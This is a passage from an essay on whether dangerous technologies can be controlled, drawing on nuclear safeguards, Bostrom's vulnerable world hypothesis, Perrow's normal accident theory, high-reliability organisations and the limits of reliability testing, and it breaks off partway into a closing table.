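Fear that others will build a technology can remove the possibility that everyone holds back. Suppose two developers would both prefer that neither build it, but each will start if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. At first each puts the chance at 40%, and both hold back. Then one hires a team as insurance. The other notices, raises its estimate to 60% and starts work, which gives the first a good reason to start too. Each can now point to the other as proof that stopping would have been pointless, although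 neither would have gone ahead without fearing that the other would.

Developers who want to avoid this have to make their restraint visible. Homeland Security News Wire reports RAND's view that secrecy about mirror life would be impractical and destabilising, and that an approach limited to American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. RAND therefore wants the United States to work with China from the start. This is almost the reverse of Szilard's plan, in which silence towards Germany made sense only if the Americans kept working.

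Someone who goes ahead because of a rival should be able to say what would change their mind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared a German one. He left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on theirs. Almost everyone else stayed, and in August 1945 the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had never been close to having one.

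## What it takes to control a dangerous technology

Once the United States had built the atomic bomb, governments could no longer prevent its invention and could only ask whether they could control it. Anyone trying to control a system needs a goal, a way to observe the system, a model that predicts what the system will do, a means of acting on it, and enough time to act before harm spreads.

The operator of a nuclear reactor normally has all of these. Her goal is a steady level of power. Instruments measure the neutrons in the core, and she can use physics to predict how the reaction will change if she slides in control rods, which absorb neutrons. She has time to act because a small share of the neutrons from uranium fission appear seconds or even a minute late. More than 99% appear almost at once, and a chain reaction that could grow on those alone would be too fast for any operator to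 control. Engineers design reactors so that the reaction normally needs the late neutrons to keep going, so its power changes slowly enough for people and machines to respond.

A controller who lacks any one of these things may have no control at all. In 1930 a few companies could easily have stopped making CFCs, but nobody could observe the gas in the open air or had a model of what it did there. If a mirror bacterium escaped, biologists might understand exactly what was happening but be unable to stop it. The means of acting are partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* includes legal authority, administrative capacity and the ability to build political support among them, along with technical skill. A minister who can legally close a factory, but would lose office for doing so, does not really control it.

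### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), showed that a controller also needs enough different responses. Suppose the weather can leave a greenhouse 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees too warm, which makes six possible disturbances. The gardener reads the thermometer and picks a setting on the cooler.

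| Cooler settings (degrees of cooling) | Possible results (degrees above target) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 |
| 0, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |

With two settings, the best she can do is halve the number of results. She needs six to hit the target every time. Provided that no single response gives the same result for two different disturbances,

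number of results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

This is the law of requisite variety. It follows from counting, so inventing a better cooler would not remove the limit. The law sets only a minimum, because a gardener with six settings and a broken thermometer would do no better than one with a single setting.

The proviso matters because a system can sometimes absorb disturbances without responding to them. Thick walls would keep out some of the heat whatever the gardener did. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only change how often it moves at random, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Engineers use the same kind of buffering when they build a thick concrete shell around a reactor, which holds in radioactive material from many different accidents.

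A regulator who cannot add responses can therefore add buffers or cut the number of disturbances. If she licenses one reactor design for a whole country, she has far fewer kinds of failure to prepare for than if every company builds its own. It is much harder to limit what people might do with a technology once millions of them have it.

### Operation, access and pace

People who say that a technology is under control may mean that it behaves as its operators intend, that only certain people can get it, or that its development is slow enough for safeguards to keep up. Nuclear weapons have separate controls for each. Coded locks on warheads are meant to control operation by preventing an unauthorised explosion. Treaties and export rules control access by limiting which countries can obtain the material for a bomb. Bans on nuclear tests give some control over pace by making new designs harder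 to develop.

Success in one of these kinds of control does not ensure success in the others. A bomb with perfect locks is still dangerous if its owner decides to use it. A laboratory may restrict a germ to trained staff, but one of them may still drop the flask. Slowing development has mostly temporary value, because it only gives the developer a chance to prepare, which she may waste.

### Why a human operator is not enough

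Governments debating weapons that choose their own targets have often demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person present is not enough. They mention an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. He helps cause the attack, but he has no information to help him decide whether it should happen.

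Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for control. One, the tracking condition, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would call off an attack on learning that children were at the target, the system must be able to detect the children, and the attack must then stop. The system must meet this condition in situations that could have arisen as well as in those that did. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. Its answers were good until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A system can therefore pass many tests without tracking what its users care about.

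The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot who will have to trust a collision-avoidance system in an emergency should check beforehand that it will let her do what she ought to do. If the system's designers made that check impossible, they are responsible.

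A system could satisfy both conditions even if its operator had little influence over it, as long as it followed the relevant reasons of other people, such as the legislators who set its rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that it could also satisfy them while doing evil. Tracing an outcome to a responsible person does not reverse it. For a technology that could kill millions, tracing is valuable mainly because someone who knows in advance that they will have to answer for a failure has reason to look for possible failures.

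### The argument for control

People who want to go ahead with a dangerous technology under control usually reason roughly as follows:

1. The technology offers large benefits that people would lose by refusing it.
2. The amount of harm depends mostly on how people build it and who holds it.
3. Developers and governments can make their means of control adequate before serious harm occurs, and keep them adequate.
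4. They should therefore go ahead under such controls.

The first premise is doubtful for mirror bacteria, because chemists can get most of the expected benefits without them. The second premise didn't hold for CFCs in spray cans, because the harm came from ordinary people using them in ordinary ways. Both premises fit nuclear power quite well. The argument also depends on the drawbacks of the controls being smaller than the benefits of the technology, which becomes important when the controls involve watching everybody.

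The third premise is usually the hardest to establish. "Adequate" has to mean adequate for the harm in question. A control that fails once in 1,000 attempts at misuse might be excellent for preventing car theft but far too weak for a germ that could kill a billion people. The controls also have to last as long as the danger does, through wars and changes of government, which a developer can rarely promise. Nuclear weapons are the best test of the premise because governments have tried to control them for eighty years.

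### The plans of 1946

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the US State Department, published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. A board of advisers led by David Lilienthal had written it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's main scientific voice. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that a ban on bombs would fail if it were policed only by inspectors. The same mines and plants could supply a power station or a weapon, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended to do with them.

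The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving only the safer work to individual countries. This would make violations easier to observe, because a country that built its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among different countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have theirs, and they might have about a year to respond before that government had bombs.

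Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations that June, added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls later. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

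The two governments could not agree on who would take the risk during the transition. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs, whereas the Soviets wanted the Americans to disarm before they could check that nobody else was arming. Baruch's terms probably made the plan easier to refuse, but Stalin had already ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb and might have rejected any plan.

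### How inspectors count nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is much less ambitious. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised not to help others get one and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Every member kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, which in practice has allowed governments to run the enrichment plants that the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed taking away from them.

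The agency's inspectors work somewhat like auditors. They compare a plant's records with what they measure, and use seals and cameras to watch material between visits. For any period,

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

IAEA inspectors set their goals in terms of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a country to make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. The IAEA's safeguards glossary also gives estimates of how long a country would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a weapon.

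| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times are for a country that has already built and tested everything else it needs. They exclude the time to move the material and assemble the bomb. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces the agency's guidance that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in roughly the time it takes to convert the material.

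That standard is hard to meet for metal. The agency has traditionally aimed to check unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, so a well-prepared government could finish the parts between two visits. Even if inspectors noticed on the first day, other governments would have little more than a week to agree on a response. Inspectors and governments have far more time with low-enriched uranium, which most power stations use.

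Some forms of material are also easier to count than others. A fuel rod is a single object with a serial number, but liquids and powders have to be measured, and no measurement is exact. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the total could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and frequent checks reduce this problem, but inspectors could not detect a small theft from such a plant by accounting alone.

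### The record since 1963

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

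This is a far better result than Kennedy feared, though it is hard to know how much the treaty contributed. Bombs are expensive, and many countries that could have built them, such as Germany and Japan, had American protection instead. But inspections probably helped such countries to hold back, because each could see that its neighbours were holding back too. An unverified promise would have done less to remove the fear that others were secretly building bombs.

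Nuclear inspections in Iraq had a serious gap because they covered only the material Iraq declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check its declared material. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

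According to Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), the most significant changes in safeguards came after 1991, when the International Atomic Energy Agency changed its whole approach to verification. From 1997, countries could sign an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places with no declared nuclear material. Inspectors also began swabbing surfaces to check for microscopic traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. When they returned to Iraq in late 2002, they found no evidence that it had restarted its nuclear programme. Better inspections did not lead to a better decision, as the United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003.

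In North Korea the inspectors detected the problem early. In 1992 their samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused them access to two waste sites and in 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002, after the Americans accused it of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had more than a decade of warning but no way of stopping the program that they were willing to use, since a war could have destroyed Seoul.

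Using force against a nuclear program can also make it harder to monitor, as happened in Iran. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained enough uranium-235 for about ten "significant quantities", the International Atomic Energy Agency's term for the approximate amount from which a bomb could be made. The bombing destroyed equipment that Iran would have needed to make weapons, but it also ended the regular inspections that would have shown other governments whether the uranium had moved. Months later, the agency still could not verify where it was.

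The countries with nuclear weapons face much weaker checks. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency found no misuse of safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan, but this finding covered only the facilities and materials under safeguards there. In the five recognised nuclear powers, the agency checked only selected facilities. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Control over access has worked fairly well, but it has not removed the existing weapons.

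### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Governments could restrict access to nuclear weapons because the material for them is difficult to make. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered that anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks secrecy would have failed because other scientists would have found the same method, and a ban on the ingredients would have failed because they were everywhere. He concludes that people would sooner or later have destroyed many cities.

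Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, and he thinks they have avoided a black one so far by luck rather than careful policy. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

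In his view, the world is in the semi-anarchic default condition because governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve the worst problems between governments. Many people also act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. An EA Forum entry traces an early form of the hypothesis to Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech in the House of Lords, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

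Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage | Greenhouse gases that warm the planet by 15°C |
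| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people would go ahead even if they were well coordinated | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

Scientists have made large errors about new physics, which makes Type 0 less far-fetched than it may sound. Before the American Castle Bravo test in 1954, they calculated a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb reached 15 because a form of lithium they had expected to stay inert also took part in the reaction.

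For the other types, Bostrom looks for remedies in the conditions that make the world vulnerable. He considers stopping technology altogether hopeless and extremely costly, but he favours slowing the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. Changing people's motives would help little with Type 1, because a handful of destructive people could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

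That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. Against Type 1, governments would need to watch people closely enough to stop almost anyone who began to prepare an attack. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and software analysing the recordings for suspicious behaviour. Against Type 2a, an international body would need the power to stop even the strongest states from using the technology. Against Type 2b, it would need the power to make every country do its part. It might also have to compel governments to police their own citizens, since one country that refused could become a base for attackers.

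Control would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which is at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each made one attempt and police stopped 99.9% of the attempts, about eight would succeed. That might be tolerable if each could destroy only a building. But if a single success could kill billions, police would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000 to have a 90% chance of stopping them all.

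Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making scenarios like homemade nuclear bombs more likely. Nuclear weapons happened to be hard to make, but that is little evidence that the next very destructive technology will be too.

### Could the remedy be worse?

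Bostrom accepts that a government able to watch everyone could also crush all opposition. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, he notes, people might never be allowed to try an alternative. Such a tyranny could fit the definition of irreversible harm better than some of the disasters it was supposed to prevent. People might recover from a catastrophe that killed 15% of them, as Europe did from the Black Death, but a world government that could detect every plot might last indefinitely.

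Bostrom replies that his hypothesis supports only a narrow power, to stop acts that almost everyone condemns and to resolve the most dangerous conflicts between states. But cameras that can detect somebody building a bomb can also detect somebody organising a strike. He also allows that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single dominant superpower could impose the necessary measures, and that its means need not be fully legitimate. A tracking condition would not protect against such misuse, since the system might follow its human rulers' reasons perfectly.

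Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to wait for clear evidence of a black ball before building such a system. A blogger might publish a method of mass destruction within days of the research behind it, whereas a surveillance network would take years to build. He suggests that governments could build the network in advance and leave most of it switched off, but concedes that this would make oppression more likely even while the system was idle. The value of keeping options open does not clearly favour either building or waiting. Waiting might leave people defenceless, but a government might never agree to dismantle a system that it had promised to use only in an emergency.

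Surveillance could also fail to identify attackers reliably. Suppose a system flags 99.9% of the 8,000 would-be attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would miss eight attackers and flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every attacker. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept locking up 100 innocent people for each real plotter, but even that ratio would require a false alarm rate ten times lower. Human reviewers could clear many of the people flagged, though every extra check takes time and gives officials another opportunity for abuse. Intrusive policing might also create more attackers by radicalising people.

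The case for these powers therefore depends heavily on how likely a Type 1 vulnerability is, and nobody has a good estimate. The case is stronger for narrower measures that Bostrom also recommends, such as background checks in certain biological laboratories. They would reduce some of the danger without creating the ability to monitor a whole population, and a later government could easily repeal them.

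The success of nuclear inspections may also be a poor guide to other technologies. A nuclear bomb requires kilograms of material that gives off radiation and has to be produced in large plants, and few people have an ordinary reason to own it. A genetic sequence can be copied as easily as a text message, and a small laboratory looks much the same whether it is making a vaccine or a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme while it was a member.

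Defenders of control can reply that developers' choices partly determine how easily a technology's equipment can be counted. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own DNA synthesis machines. Inspectors would then have only a few sites to watch, much as they do with enrichment plants. He also advises against research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because a smaller and more efficient plant would be easier to hide. Both proposals depend on acting early. If thousands of laboratories already had DNA synthesis machines, for example, inspectors would first have to find them.

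## Why control of complex systems is limited

An operator can control a nuclear reactor only while the instruments show what is happening in the core and the operator understands how the plant will respond. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some technologies both conditions will sooner or later fail together, however well people design and run them. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, though they can be very rare.

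### Normal accident theory

Any part of a plant can fail, including its design, its procedures and its staff. Engineers add backups and alarms, which deal with most failures that happen one at a time. But sometimes two or more small failures happen together and affect each other in a way nobody foresaw. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 41 billion possible combinations of four failed parts. Almost all of them would be harmless, but nobody could check every one in advance to find the exceptions.

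Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes two properties that make a system prone to normal accidents. In a system with complex interactions, parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned. For example, a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another links two stages that could have stayed separate. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure can spread before anyone works out what is wrong.

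| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Assembly line | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear plant |

A dam is tightly coupled, so when it breaks the damage spreads at once, but anyone can see what happened. A university has complex interactions, so unexpected things happen constantly, but a colleague can take an absent teacher's class. A nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and complex, and the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling calls for central command, because responses have to be fast and coordinated. Complex interactions call for giving authority to the operators on the spot, because only they can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. Perrow doubts that an organisation can centralise authority and delegate it at the same time.

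Adding safeguards may not help, since each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, for example, began during a test of a new safety system.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory from an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Its reactor had two separate loops of water. The primary loop carried heat from the core to the secondary loop, where the heat turned water into steam to drive a turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so the core still needed cooling.

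Backup pumps started, but no water got through because someone had left the valves on their pipes closed. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. Operators told the President's Commission investigating the accident that a maintenance tag had hidden one of the lights. They also missed the other, and did not open the valves for eight minutes.

Meanwhile, pressure rose in the primary loop and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had shut, but the light showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off. The company had installed the light after a relief valve stuck open at the plant a year earlier.

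Cooling water was now escaping from the primary loop. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators had no gauge for the water level around the core, because the vessel holding it was always full in normal operation. They relied instead on the water level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was high even as the core lost water. Emergency pumps had begun forcing water in, but the operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the flow. When the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, the operators turned them off, and the core overheated.

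According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, coolant equal to more than a third of the system's capacity escaped through an open relief valve in the first 100 minutes. The accident would have stayed minor if the valve had closed, if the operators had noticed the leak and shut a second valve behind it, or if they had left the emergency pumps running. The leak lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone who had just arrived realised what was wrong. By then the core was badly damaged, and more than half of it melted. The building around the reactor kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The NRC estimates that the 2 million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

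Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island: the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light. The operators could easily have handled any one of these if it had happened by itself. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, instead attributes the accident to bad management and poor communication. Plenty of evidence supports that view. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Before the accident, the pipe beyond the relief valve had been so hot that the company's own rules required operators to close the second valve, but they had not. In 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake of cutting the emergency flow. They found the fault in about 20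 minutes, and the plant was running at low power, so little harm resulted. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors wanted to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

Hopkins seems right to me about this accident. But Perrow agrees that the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. He claims that one would eventually have happened even if the company had tried hard, and we can't tell from a badly run plant whether that is true.

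*The limits of normal accident theory*, by Hopkins, also criticizes the theory for covering very few accidents and defining its terms poorly. Perrow himself says that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were avoidable, because people had made large mistakes. The worst industrial disasters of the period were therefore not the kind his theory calls inevitable. Perrow thinks catastrophes are rare partly because so many things have to coincide. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as the one at Bhopal, which killed thousands, but each time a necessary condition was missing, such as a crowd downwind.

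### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that run dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. They and the psychologist Karl Weick became known as high-reliability researchers. Much of their evidence came from watching people work on American aircraft carriers and in air traffic control centres.

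On an aircraft carrier, jets land in quick succession on a short, moving deck loaded with fuel and weapons. Many of the crew are very young, and a large share leave every year. The formal hierarchy is strict, but when flying gets busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Several people watch each landing and talk constantly over the radio, so if one makes a mistake, another is likely to notice. The crew also reward people for reporting their own errors. When a seaman on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in, the crew sent the airborne planes to bases on land until the tool was found. He received a public commendation the next day.

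La Porte and Paula Consolini described something similar in air traffic control. When bad weather or heavy traffic puts a controller under strain, colleagues gather round the screen to watch for problems and suggest ways to reroute aircraft. When the pressure eases, everyone returns to the usual chain of command. If these accounts are right, an organisation can avoid Perrow's management dilemma by changing how it makes decisions as conditions change.

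It is less clear how far the findings apply elsewhere. Perrow points out that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once aircraft had separation rules and narrow routes to follow, so it is no longer a strong test of his theory. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider the researchers' conclusions of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Carrier crews also practise the same operations thousands of times and see small things go wrong every day. Because the researchers chose organisations with good records, they could not tell how many others had the same habits and still suffered accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) asks whether such organisations are "more chimera than reality".

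### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear explosion or war, which seemed to support the high-reliability view. The armed forces also had much of what the high-reliability researchers recommended, including money, discipline, constant training and several layers of safeguards. Sagan searched military archives for the reasons for this record. If the high-reliability researchers were right, he should have found few serious close calls and evidence that people had learned from them. If Perrow was right, there should have been more close calls, some caused by safeguards, and people should have had reasons to hide them.

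Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an Air Force centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. But at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for fighter pilots to take off instead. The Air Force had moved fighters armed with nuclear weapons to bases like this one so that a surprise attack would not destroy them all. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they assumed war had begun. They were heading for take-off when an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

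The shared alarm and the scattering of the fighters were both precautions, but a wiring fault at one base combined them into a danger that neither would have created alone. Sagan argues in *Limits of safety*, a conference summary, that extra safety devices often contain hidden faults that can disable several of them at once. He also argues that failures spread quickly through a tightly coupled system, and that people's own interests limit what their organisation learns from its mistakes. Perrow reports that Sagan, in his comparison, found high-reliability theory inadequate.

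La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that he and his colleagues had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident, and that they had been describing unusual organisations rather than proposing a rival to Perrow's theory. The evidence is also ambiguous. The case of the officer on the runway could show that the system worked, because somebody caught the error, or that it nearly failed. If Perrow's supporters count both accidents and near-accidents as evidence for his theory, it is hard to see what record would count against it.

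Perrow complains that accident investigators blame whatever conditions they find at the site without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident. His complaint also applies to researchers who search for near-accidents without counting the alerts that caused no trouble. Hopkins argues that explaining accidents by interests and power, as Sagan partly does, replaces Perrow's theory instead of extending it. Sagan's research shows that nuclear weapons were less safe than the absence of disaster suggested, but not that a disaster was bound to happen eventually.

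### The limits of testing

The dispute is hard to settle because both sides are arguing about very rare events. Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to prove that a system is safe by testing it. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of running a system for *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

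*T* = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. These figures follow from the model that Butler and Finelli used in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) to show that testing alone could not establish the reliability of flight-control programs. If engineers change the program during the test, they have to start again or assume that the change did no harm.

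Engineers often make a system reliable by combining several less reliable parts and calculating how rarely they will fail together. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and the computer follows the majority. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in only about three runs in a trillion (3*p*², where *p* is one in a million). But teams working on the same problem may get the same difficult part wrong. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases, they found far more shared errors than there would have been if the errors were independent.

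Even a long test can miss errors that versions of a program share. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but share an error that appears once in 10 million hours. A tester who saw no shared error in 100 years might conclude that the versions fail independently, and would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Tests have to resemble real use, and nobody can be sure that they do. To check whether a jet engine can survive a bird strike, regulators fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. According to *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), experts still argue about the species, number and speed of the birds. Even a good test of one engine doesn't show how often a flock will hit two engines at once. The planners at Fukushima overlooked this kind of shared failure when they assumed that the backup generators would fail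 independently.

### Why airliners are reliable anyway

American regulators nevertheless require each safety-critical system on an airliner to fail less than once in a billion flight hours, and the record of most modern aircraft is consistent with their assessments. Downer, a British sociologist, attributes this to how little new airliners differ from earlier ones. Manufacturers have refined the same basic design for almost seventy years. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after air forces had used them for decades, although adopting them sooner would have saved a great deal of fuel. Regulators can therefore estimate a new aircraft's reliability from the service record of earlier ones, regardless of the official calculations.

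That record also includes many crashes that investigators have learned from. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in the early 1950s, investigators found that the metal had cracked at the corners of the squarish windows. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a disaster*, calls a failure an "epistemic accident" when it results from a mistaken belief that engineers had no good reason to doubt. Engineers can learn more from such an accident than from one of Perrow's coincidences, because a mistaken belief about metal will keep causing crashes until somebody corrects it, whereas the same four failures may never occur together again.

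Concorde departed radically from the usual design, with a new wing shape, new alloys and much higher speeds. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, which Downer considers at least ten times worse than the record of ordinary airliners. One crash is a small sample, but if the true rate had been one per million flights, the chance of any crash in that many flights would have been only about 5%.

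Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a familiar design can create false confidence. It was a version of an aircraft from the 1960s, but its new software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An older model's long safety record is good evidence about a new model only if engineers recognise which changes matter.

Nuclear plants have no comparable record. There were about 400 reactors in 2011, and Downer estimates that even if all had run without an accident since the beginning of the nuclear age, they would have accumulated only about a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the reliability regulators require. Reactors also differ from one another far more than airliners do. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts stressed that little could be inferred from those designs about the safety of other plants. By the same reasoning, years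 of safe operation at one plant are weak evidence that another is safe.

The case for accepting limits on control is strongest when a technology is new, changes faster than people gain experience with it, and has not yet had small failures they could learn from. Aircraft carrier crews and airlines became reliable by practising and by correcting many small errors and some fatal ones. Developers of a new system may copy their habits but will still lack their experience. They may not be able to gain it safely, because an airliner crash kills at most a few hundred people, while the first serious failure of another technology might kill far more.

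Overconfidence in controls can also leave people less prepared for a failure. Downer says American officials stopped examining the consequences of major reactor accidents after a 1975 study judged such accidents too unlikely to matter. Planners then designed evacuations for small leaks, and companies continued to build several reactors on one site, where an accident at one could endanger the others.

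Perrow partly agrees with the objection that we should avoid building such systems rather than tolerate their failures. He thinks people should abandon some systems with great potential for catastrophe, and make others smaller, simpler or less tightly coupled. In 1984 he wanted to give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict recombinant DNA research and some shipping, and keep chemical plants and air travel while making them safer. He considered how bad the worst accident could be and how bad it would be to do without the technology, as well as how likely an accident was. Doing without nuclear power now looks worse than he allowed, given the estimated deaths from coal smoke after Germany closed its reactors.

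## Accepting limits: resilience and correctable decisions

Perrow mainly recommended abandoning or shrinking the most dangerous of the systems that nobody can fully control. Other writers who accept that control has limits disagree about what a developer should have to do before going ahead.

| Position | What a developer must do before going ahead |
|---|---|
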